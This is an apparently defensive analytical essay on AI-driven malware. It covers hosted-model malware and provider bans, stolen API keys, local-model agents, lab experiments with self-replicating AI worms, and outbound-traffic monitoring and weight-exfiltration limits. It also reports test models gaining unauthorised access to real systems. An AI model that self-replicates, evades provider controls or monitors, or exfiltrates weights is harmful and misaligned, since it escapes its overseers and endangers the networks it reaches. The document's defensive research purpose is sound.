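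Estimates of the delay in years differ even more. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, suggested that Stuxnet may have set Iran back by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Langner estimated two years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, saw at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

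Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". The IAEA's figures show that the plant's performance improved every year, including when Stuxnet was supposedly destroying centrifuges. Barzashka suggests that Iran may even have benefited, because it learned from the attack to protect its nuclear sites better and could continue its programme quietly while other governments believed it had suffered a major setback.

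Stuxnet could have destroyed centrifuges even while production rose, because Iran was installing new ones and replacing broken ones throughout. Barzashka accepts that output might have risen faster without Stuxnet. But the production figures make the highest estimate hard to believe. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The loss of several hundred centrifuges and a fairly short delay would fit both the replacements and the growth in output.

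The attackers may not have known much more than this. If the computers next to the controllers had no outside connection, Stuxnet could not report directly to the attackers whether a rotor had broken. Unless they had a source inside the plant, the attackers may have had to read the inspectors' reports to find out whether their program was working.

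## What changes when the outside link leads to an AI model and not to a person?

Stuxnet's makers had to work out every step before launch. A program that consults a hosted AI model can get its next step during the attack, but it then depends on the model's provider, which usually wants to stop the attack, rather than on an operator who wants it to succeed.

The first known real attack using malware that gets commands from an AI model came in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL, or LAMEHUG, against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to a model on Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models, which returned commands for collecting documents and details of the computer. The malware ran those commands and sent the results to the attackers' server.

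The attackers had written the requests in advance, so the model worked out how to collect the documents but did not choose what to collect. The attackers still needed their own server to receive the documents.

### The Ransomware 3.0 experiment

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at New York University, that leaves far more to the model. The prototype surveys a computer, picks out the files that matter, decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the victim a ransom note. It carries instructions in ordinary English, which the model turns into code during the attack, and nobody gives it orders after it starts.

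The researchers ran the prototype 30 times, on stand-ins for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each time they hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred files. The larger of their two models found 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%, but on the controller both found fewer than half. The prototype then carried out the chosen attack on at least 90% of the files it had picked. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs where its code worked at all. In rare cases, such mistakes could make files impossible to recover.

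These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The prototype also had an easier job than real ransomware, because the researchers put it on the machine themselves and it did not try to spread, gain extra permissions or hide from security software. They never used it outside a controlled test environment and released no usable copy.

The researchers ran the models on their own server, which the test machine reached over a local network. They did this partly because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware, and may then suspend the account or revoke the key that identifies the paying customer. The experiment therefore showed that a model could direct the attack, but did not test whether a provider would have allowed it. No provider could cut off an attacker who used the same setup, but the program would still stop if it lost its link to the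 attacker's server.

The larger model refused some requests, even with no provider involved. It often declined to write code for reading private files, and on the company server that step succeeded in only 10% of runs. The smaller model managed it every time. But in one run that the researchers recorded in detail, the larger model refused to help read the files, and the prototype still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive ones; the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

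### A program with four models to ask

CLOSEDQUORUM is malware meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Its developer designed it to consult models from commercial providers (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google). The models choose its next action from a short list, though one of the listed actions had no code to carry it out in the copy that Cisco Talos analysed. The malware falls somewhere between scripted autonomy and generated planning, because the developer fixed the possible actions and left the models to choose among them.

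Talos worked this out by reading the code. Fetterman writes that the public version had placeholder keys and a dummy address for its reports, so Talos never saw the whole system run. He adds that development versions included a way to add real keys. Talos has not confirmed that anyone used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim, but it did connect the developer to posts about stolen payment cards on criminal forums, going back to 2025. So there is less evidence that CLOSEDQUORUM works than that Ransomware 3.0 does, but more reason to think its developer meant to use it.

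Talos found the malware through its CAIRN project, which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as a research toolkit for finding, classifying and tracking malware that uses AI. CAIRN works from information about files, so researchers don't have to download or run the malware (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). It separates files that merely contain AI-related text from those that seem to use AI, and has a further category for confirmed malware families. A file can mention a model without ever contacting one, so counting every file that mentions a model would exaggerate the threat.

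Other findings from late 2026 do involve real attacks. In *NIK C2*, Raghuprasad (2026) reported that Talos had seen attackers using a command-and-control framework with built-in AI. Such frameworks normally help operators manage infected machines, so this is not evidence that the operators had become unnecessary. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) is more direct evidence of autonomy. It describes attackers who used an open-source AI agent framework to break into organisations without directing each step. The framework is called Cairn, but it is not Talos's project.

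### What a provider can do

Police had to take over Emotet's servers before they could control what its infected machines received, but when malware relies on an AI model, the model provider already runs the servers it contacts. The provider can refuse requests, limit how many a customer makes, suspend the account, and keep records of what was asked. If every copy of the malware uses the same key, revoking that key cuts them all off from the model at once, wherever the infected computers are.

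If CLOSEDQUORUM lost access to all its models, it would wait and try again rather than fall back on a default action, according to Fetterman, whom Decipher quotes. It would sit idle on the infected computer, like the order-taker in the office example, and could start again if a provider's answers came back.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, handles such cases. The company looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to identify who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards.

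A program called PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in June 2025, while its makers were still developing it and before it could compromise a computer. Google stopped it by disabling the accounts and other resources behind it.

A provider's records can also expose an ordinary command channel. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's command server and its encryption key, details that defenders usually have to extract from captured malware. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

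### How many attackers providers have caught

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones it had enough detail to analyse. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

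This count does not separate programs that ran without orders from people typing requests. It includes accounts from one case similar to the planner in the office example. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run commands, steal passwords and make tactical decisions. The operators had to step in at only a few important moments.

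By 2026 this way of working was more common among the attackers Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Chinese-speaking group's agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while its members were away. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group. The company chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how common such operations are among all misuse.

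The figures also don't show what share of attackers providers catch, because a provider can't count misuse it never notices. A rise in bans could come from more attacks, better detection or both. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it. This is encouraging, but the finding would also leave out any misuse Anthropic didn't notice.

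### Why a refusal or a ban may not be enough

Attackers can often get past a model's refusals. In August 2026 Cisco Talos reported that safeguards gave little protection in the evidence it examined, and that most attackers persuaded models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Talos worked from traces that attackers left behind, and those who gave up after a refusal may have left fewer, so the real success rate could be lower than this evidence suggests.

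The malware's traffic is also hard to tell from ordinary use. Fetterman points out that thousands of legitimate applications contact the same providers every day. A company could block access to all AI providers, but that would also cut off its own staff and software. The provider has a similar problem, because a request for code that lists files or describes a computer might come from an administrator doing routine work.

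Stolen keys make this harder still, because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. Anthropic found that one political hacker had run a campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic customers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Revoking a stolen key stops the attacker but may also break the owner's software until the owner installs a new key.

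Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI model credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A bill of that size should alert the owner, but one program's requests might not. Raz and colleagues estimated that a complete run of their prototype would cost about $0.70 at a commercial provider's prices, which a large company could easily miss on a monthly bill.

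A program that can use several AI providers is harder to cut off, because a refusal or ban by one may not stop it. Defenders against Conficker faced a similar problem with its long lists of web addresses. CLOSEDQUORUM has only a few providers, but they are separate companies in several countries. Each sees only the requests it receives, so one may ban an account while another does not know that anything is wrong.

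Attackers who direct their tools by hand also use more than one provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly stopping people who appeared to use several models. The 2026 report adds that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Providers can reduce the advantage of using several providers by warning one another, and Anthropic says it shares information with other companies where appropriate.

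In Fetterman's assessment, CLOSEDQUORUM's design "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations". The program can run while its operator sleeps, but it can stall when a model refuses a request, a provider limits requests or the program can't use an answer. This exchange helps defenders most when the program can't replace a provider or key it loses.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, used Gemini to work out where to tap and swipe on the screen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that the program's operators could send it new Gemini keys through their command channel, so it could recover if Google revoked the old ones. Google disabled the accounts and other resources linked to the attackers. Cutting the operator's link to a program like this would not stop the model from directing it, but would make a later ban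 much more likely to last, because the operator could no longer send a new key.

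## What can an agent do with a model running on the machine itself?

Google could cut PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY off from its models because both programs had to request each answer from Google. A program that runs its own copy of a model has no account to ban or key to revoke, and no company sees its requests. How much harm it can do then depends on how good a model it can run on the machines it reaches. Several research groups tried to measure this in 2026.

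### How the loop works with a local model

An agent scaffold works in rounds. It collects information about the machine or network and gives it to the model, along with the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next step. The scaffold carries out that step and adds the result to the text for the next round. The rounds continue until the program reaches its goal or runs out of attempts.

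With a local model, none of this text leaves the machine. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which its developer set during training. Anyone who has the file and a computer with enough memory can run it for as long as they like. After the developer has published the file and the operator has set the goal and launched the agent, the loop can run without either of them.

That is why cutting every outside link did not stop the planner with a local model in the office example. The example assumed that the program had permission to delete the records and that its computer could run the model.

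A local model may also refuse harmful requests, because developers train most models to do so and the effects of that training are stored in the model file. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told several open-weight models to break into test servers. One model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and another in none of 31.

A model's refusals give weaker protection when the attacker has its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse. A developer who publishes the weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor requests and ban users.

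An attacker who runs the model on a separate server, as in the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, still leaves defenders a link to cut. To remove that link, the attacker has to get the model onto the infected machine or another machine at the same site.

### What an ordinary computer can manage

*Tiny Enough to Break In* reports an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Researchers at the University of Virginia used it in an isolated lab against a single machine full of known flaws, of the kind security students practise on. They counted each service on the target as a task, which the agent completed only if it proved it could run commands there.

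In each of three runs, the model kept working for about four minutes without an operator or an outside company, reading results, choosing actions and trying again after failures. It was a poor attacker, completing 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%).

The model completed the same two tasks in every run, and in both, the first scan of the target made the answer obvious. When it had to work out the next step, it never gained access. It invented commands that don't exist and sometimes mistook a failure for progress. After a step failed, it often proposed the same step in different words.

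The model may have contributed nothing even to the two successes. Handwritten software around it had ranked the target's weak points and put the easiest one first. The researchers did not test that software without the model, and they accept that it might have done just as well. Step-by-step guides to the practice machine have also been online for years, so the model may have reproduced answers from its training data. The model ran on the researchers' side of the lab, so the experiment did not test how it would perform on the victim's computer.

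The paper argues that a success rate of one in ten is still dangerous when an attempt is very easy to repeat. That argument would be stronger if the failures were random, but the agent got into the same two services each time and never into the others, so more attempts on the same machine would probably have gained little. If someone ran the agent against thousands of different machines, it would get into the ones with an equally obvious flaw, but scripted worms such as WannaCry can already do that.

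An eight-billion-parameter model is still large for malware to carry. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The models had to write code for two jobs that malware does after a break-in, listing a computer's folders and creating a hidden way back in. This was less than the Virginia researchers had asked of their models, since these models did not have to break into anything or choose what to do next.

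Under the best conditions, the largest model produced working code for both jobs 99 to 100% of the time, in each of two programming languages. But the researchers counted a success if any one of five attempts worked, so single attempts may have failed more often. They also described the job as an algorithm, so the model had to write the code but not devise the plan. Results varied a great deal with how they posed the task.

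Someone who can write out the algorithm can usually write the code too, and finished code works the same way every time. So for jobs this narrow, a very small model adds little to what scripted malware can do, and nothing in the study suggests it could direct a whole attack. Hortea and colleagues think even these models are too demanding for widespread use in current malware, but that this may change as small models improve.

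### What a stronger machine makes possible

Larger models run on *graphics processors* (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a 2025 open-weight model that fits on one data-centre GPU. They wanted to know whether an agent with a model of that size could spread through a network by itself. WannaCry carried a fixed attack, so the right patch stopped it. A worm that worked out a separate attack for each machine would be much harder to patch against.

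The researchers built a sealed network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. They planted at least one flaw in each machine, of a kind that attackers commonly exploit. In each of fifteen runs, they released the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share controlled as 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws, not by the 33 machines. In some runs the worm reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps from the start.

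The model-driven worm took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to answer hundreds of requests for each target. A worm with a ready-made attack can spread as fast as the network allows. Only 44% of the model-driven worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In about two thirds of the failures, the model found the right flaw and picked a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it.

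Repeated attempts made up for much of this. When one copy of the worm failed against a machine, other copies tried again, sometimes with a different approach. Retrying had not helped the agent in the Virginia experiment, but the worm used a stronger model with far more elaborate software around it, and its new attempts differed enough for some to succeed.

The counts look reliable because the researchers checked the machines directly. They did not trust the worm's logs, since it had rewritten its own code several times after a failed attempt. Earlier evaluations had concluded that models this small were too weak to pose a serious threat of this kind, and Guan and colleagues present their results as a challenge to that conclusion.

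A real company would be harder to attack, though. Every machine in the lab had a flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or any other active defence. The researchers call this open layout a worst case. For safety, they left out anything that would help the worm hide. Their results are good evidence about vulnerable, undefended machines, but much weaker evidence about a network with a few weak machines among many well-protected ones.

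The worm also did not fully support itself in the main runs. The lab had only 30 GPUs, so a shared pool ran the model for every copy of the worm, including copies on machines that were supposed to have their own GPU. Switching off the pool would have stopped them all. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its own model on a captured machine with a real GPU and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence for a self-sufficient worm therefore comes from combining two experiments.

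Air and colleagues at Palisade Research focused on that second ability. They counted a run as successful only if the agent broke into a server, copied a model and its scaffold there, and got the new copy to answer questions. The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it.

Excluding refusals, the four open-weight models tested produced a working copy in 0%, 13%, 19% and 33% of runs. Breaking in was easier than copying. The largest model gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. An attacker who only wants to erase or steal files doesn't need to install a model on the victim's server, so the 64% figure is more relevant to those harms.

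Hosted models did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Each copied an open-weight model that the researchers had stored on the attacking machine, since a hosted model has no access to its own weights. Air and colleagues included hosted models to estimate what open-weight models might soon be able to do. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, reached 6%.

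In one demonstration, researchers started an agent once, on a machine in Canada. The agent put a working copy of itself on a server in the United States. That copy put another on a server in Finland, which in turn put one on a server in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

A single chain can't show how often this would work. In lab runs that left each copy to start the next one, only 3 of 48 produced a working copy. The researchers had also arranged for each copy to already know the name of its next target. Outside the lab, an agent would have to find a server it could reach, with a flaw it could exploit and enough GPU memory for the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main obstacle in practice.

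### What the agents still needed from elsewhere

The worm did not need an operator or an AI provider, but it used outside information. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. To do so, it had to read public advisories about the flaws while running. The lab had no live internet connection, so the researchers supplied the advisories inside it. The worm wasn't designed to work wholly offline, and outside a lab it would have to fetch the advisories from the internet or get them from its operator.

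If defenders cut such a worm's outside links, it would keep its existing knowledge but get no information about new flaws, and defenders would patch the ones it could already exploit over time. Stuxnet's valve attack would similarly have stopped working once Iran had rearranged its cascades. The worm would probably stay dangerous for longer, because many of the weaknesses it found were problems such as default passwords and badly chosen settings, which software updates don't correct. It identified these about as often as documented software flaws.

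Most copies of the worm would also still depend on a link to a model, because only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU. The design called for copies on the other machines to send their questions to a captured machine that had one. These links don't use the firm's outside connection, so closing it would not break them. A defender who could separate machines inside the building might still cut some copies off from the model.

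Air and colleagues' agents mostly copied the model from the machine they were running on, so the new copy needed nothing from outside. In a smaller number of runs, the agent downloaded the model from a public website. It could not have done this on an isolated network, where it would have had to transfer the whole file itself. For the largest model, the file was about 119 gigabytes, and defenders have some chance of noticing a transfer that large.

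### How far behind open-weight models are

The best AI models are *closed*, meaning their developers keep the weights private. An attacker who wants to run a model without its developer's cooperation normally has to use an open-weight one, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones gives some idea of what local agents will be able to do and when.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the date when a closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November. Raschka counted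 only closed models that the public can use, so the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores as 160 for the best open-weight model and 171 for the two leading closed ones. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison was also made too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights.

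AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from tests of separate skills, and the longer one from simulated networks where a model had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave the network tests less weight because it had fewer of them. Those networks also had no active defenders, so a good score does not prove that a model could attack a well-run company.

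On 8 December the gap was still roughly the same, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried.

These comparisons suggest that Air and colleagues' results for open-weight models are already out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of their runs. AISI found that by June an open-weight model could match it on tests of separate skills, but on the 32-step attack that model got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5, which had succeeded in 16% of Air and colleagues' runs. The newer open-weight model's success rate on Air and colleagues' tests could therefore be anywhere from roughly 16% to 81%, and the two sets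 of tests are too different to narrow that range.

AISI treats the gap of four to seven months as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without the safeguards. Some organisations take most of a year to replace an old server, so this is a short time for them.

### Why the best models are hard to run

An agent can run a published model only on a computer with enough memory to hold its weights. The model in *Tiny Enough to Break In* ran on an ordinary computer, but the one that drove the worm needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest in Air and colleagues' study needed two such GPUs. Air and colleagues put the rental cost at $1 to $2 an hour for one GPU and $5 to $8 for a more powerful pair.

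The leading open-weight models are far bigger. Kimi K3, the version before K3.1, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), 23 times as many as the largest open-weight model Air and colleagues tested. If it used as much memory per parameter as that model, it would need about 2.7 terabytes just to load, which would take more than thirty of the GPUs used for the worm. Compression could reduce this considerably, but not enough for the model to fit on an office computer.

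*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. This is weaker evidence of a barrier to attackers than it may seem, because Moonshot was trying to serve many customers at once and an attacker might need only one copy of the model.

An attacker could run a model this large on rented or stolen computers elsewhere, but each infected machine would then need a connection to those computers. So unless the victim owns a large set of GPUs, an attacker currently can't use the strongest open-weight models without an outside connection.

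That choice is getting easier for attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming GPU match the best models of any kind within a year. If the trend has continued, a good gaming computer could run a model comparable to today's leading closed models by the end of 2027. Air and colleagues note that their most successful open-weight model, which reached 33%, is already within Epoch AI's size limit for such hardware.

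Most office computers lack even a gaming GPU, and Air and colleagues say that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. For the firm in the office example, the hardware it owns matters more than how recent the latest model is. If none of its machines can run a capable model, a planner that loses its outside links has to use a model like the Virginia researchers', which succeeded only when the answer was obvious.

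### Why some experts doubt the practical threat

Adrian Sanabria, who writes for security practitioners, thinks criminals want easy money and avoid extra work unless forced to do it. He points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that years-old software flaws still work well for them. He was writing about whether attackers would use AI to discover new flaws, but the argument also applies to local models. A model is one more thing to install, needs hardware the victim may not have, and makes mistakes that a tested script would not.

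The available evidence from real attacks fits this view. PROMPTSTEAL relied on a hosted model. With a stolen key, an attacker can use a better model than most victims' computers could run, and someone else pays for it. All the experiments with local models described here took place in labs.

Cost may not hold attackers back for long. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated networks cost about $46 with the leading open-weight model of the time and about $85 with comparable closed models. An attempt with a second open-weight model cost $1.19 but did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who can get new attacks at that price has less reason to rely on old flaws. But this result is evidence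 only that a model can produce attacks in a lab, not that it can run unattended on a victim's network.

That same month brought a wave of announcements of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but thought the strain on security teams looked like a sign of the system working, because more people were now fixing flaws. The announcements affect how well a local agent would work, since each new flaw is a possible way into a machine until its owner installs the fix. They don't show that anyone was using such an agent.

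Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out a whole attack. While stolen keys work and bans come late, an attacker gains little by switching from a strong hosted model to a weaker local one. Attackers may switch sooner if providers get better at refusing requests, catching stolen keys and warning one another, because the local model would then seem more dependable.

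## What does monitoring outbound traffic still catch?

A company that monitors its outbound traffic may notice a planner's requests to a hosted model, but a planner with a local model makes no such requests. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without approval, notes that a network monitor "does not see local models at all".

The argument against relying on outbound monitoring has three premises and a conclusion:

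1. Outbound monitoring can reveal a program only through traffic that the program sends, or tries to send, out of the site.
2. A program that plans with a local model needs no outbound traffic to work out its next step.
3. A program can complete some harms entirely inside the site.
4. Outbound monitoring may therefore give no warning when such a program causes one of those harms.

Monitoring outbound traffic can still catch malware that doesn't need its operator, because malware often sends traffic it could do without. Stuxnet reported to its operators even though the sabotage didn't depend on the reports. Malware can work without an operator by following a script, as NotPetya did, or by using a local model to plan steps that nobody worked out in advance.

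### What an isolated program still sends

Outbound monitoring covers failed connection attempts as well as successful ones. A firewall can log the connections it blocks, so defenders can keep learning from attempts to use a link after they have cut it.

Monitoring outbound traffic is easiest at a site that should send nothing. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. If that environment was supposed to be offline, a monitor could have raised an alarm at any internet traffic. Finding such incidents afterwards is much harder. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, mentioned that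 Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and asked whether the company could be sure there were only three incidents.

A lack of alarms is weak evidence that there are no new infections. Symantec stopped seeing new infections in Iran in August 2010, probably because Iran had blocked the traffic Symantec was counting.

A program that can plan without outside help may still go online for information. Outside the lab, Guan and colleagues' worm would have to do this to exploit the newest flaws. An agent that already has permission to delete the records it is targeting has much less reason to go online.

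The model also has to get onto the site. Even an eight-billion-parameter model is usually several gigabytes, which is a lot of data for an office computer to receive unexpectedly. Defenders who measure only outbound traffic may overlook this incoming data.

### Harm that stays inside the site

In December 2025, attackers struck Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one of the programs they used to destroy files had no way to contact a command server. The program also made no attempt to hide from security software, so monitoring on the machines had a better chance of catching it than outbound monitoring did. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, describes this as the first attack on the country's energy sector with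 a purely destructive aim. It also identifies a second heat and power plant as a target.

Before destroying anything, the attackers broke into the internal network and mapped its systems, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. If they directed that work remotely, outbound monitoring could have exposed them at that stage, even though the file-destroying program sent no outbound traffic. An agent with a local model might also do the mapping itself, and defenders would then lose that earlier warning too.

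Monitoring outbound traffic can still catch espionage, because stolen documents are useless to a spy until they reach the spy. It can also catch criminals who threaten to publish stolen files, since they have to get the files out too. If they only lock the files, their messages with the victim give no useful warning, because the bargaining starts after the harm has happened and the victim can do it from any computer.

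| Harm | Does it need outbound traffic? | What outbound monitoring can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Yes, unless someone carries the data out | The data leaving, though a small amount may not stand out |
| Theft of model weights | Yes, a very large amount, unless someone carries the weights out | An unusually heavy or long transfer |
| Remotely steered intrusion | Yes, for as long as the operator steers it | Contact with the operator |
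| Sabotage in place | No, if the program already has its plan, tools and access | Earlier preparation over an outside link |
| Spread within a site | No | Contact with the outside that the program could do without |

### Limits on how much can leave

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model locally, where its provider can't refuse their requests or ban them. Stealing the weights over a network requires moving a very large file out of the company that made the model, whether a person, a script or an AI agent plans the theft. Controls on outbound traffic are therefore still just as useful against this kind of theft.

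Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights, and security systems can block unusual flows. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower the allowed rate over time, until even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

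*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text from language models, argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief "cannot steal more than 10 GB of anything", whatever the method.

A limit on outbound traffic protects large files better than small ones. Anthropic says its model weights run to several terabytes. If a model's weights filled 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, stealing them would take at least 200 days. Under the same limit, a thief could take a 5-gigabyte customer database in half a day.

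The limit also restricts what the company can send to its own users. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a cap built into hardware that would hold "even if attempts go undetected". But they assume the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, and call for other controls where they aren't.

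A company can stay further below its cap on outbound data by processing results inside the protected area and sending out only what people need. It can also compress its models' answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text generally compresses much better than model weights, so compression lets a company lower the cap without cutting off its users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends also requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request.

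A cap protects only the exits it covers. Under the draft standard, transfers too big for the cap would travel on encrypted storage devices, which would need guarding. Defenders may also overlook a link as a possible attack route. In Poland, CERT Polska investigated for more than three months and found that the attack involved a private mobile-data network, a route investigators had not seen attackers use before.

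Anthropic designed its protections mainly for criminals, activists and corporate spies, and says they are not enough against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The company still listed bandwidth limits among ten notable controls in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary. But the public version leaves out Anthropic's caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell how well the limits work.

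### What losing the outbound signal costs

Many companies monitor both their machines and their outbound traffic, and we can estimate how much detection they lose when an attack sends nothing out. In this illustrative example, a company faces 100 attacks. Outbound monitoring catches 60% of them and monitoring on the machines catches 30%. The two are independent, so whether one catches an attack doesn't affect the other's chance of catching it.

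Of 100 attacks, outbound monitoring catches 60. Monitoring on the machines catches 30% of the remaining 40, which is 12, so the company catches 72 in all. If the attackers switch to programs that send nothing out, the company catches only 30 and misses 70 instead of 28.

Real monitors are probably not independent, since a careless attacker may set off both and a careful one may set off neither. If outbound monitoring catches every attack that machine monitoring catches, the two together catch 60. Losing the outbound signal then leaves the company with 30 fewer detections, compared with 42 fewer in the independent case. If the two never catch the same attack, they catch 90 together, and losing the outbound signal leaves 60 fewer.

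The 30% of attacks that machine monitoring catches could change too. It might fall if analysts examine a machine closely only after a network alert, or rise because a local model gives the monitoring something extra to detect. If it stayed at 30%, the company would need another independent monitor that caught 60% of attacks, as the lost one did, to get back to 72%.

### What defenders can see on the machines

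A local model takes up storage, memory and computing power. *Tiny Enough to Break In* reports that its agent used less than 50 megabytes of memory and under one per cent of a processor, but those figures exclude the model, which ran separately. The paper predicts that a model on a victim's computer would use far more and be much easier to notice. Most office computers have no reason to run a model. On servers that do run AI models, defenders need to know which models belong there.

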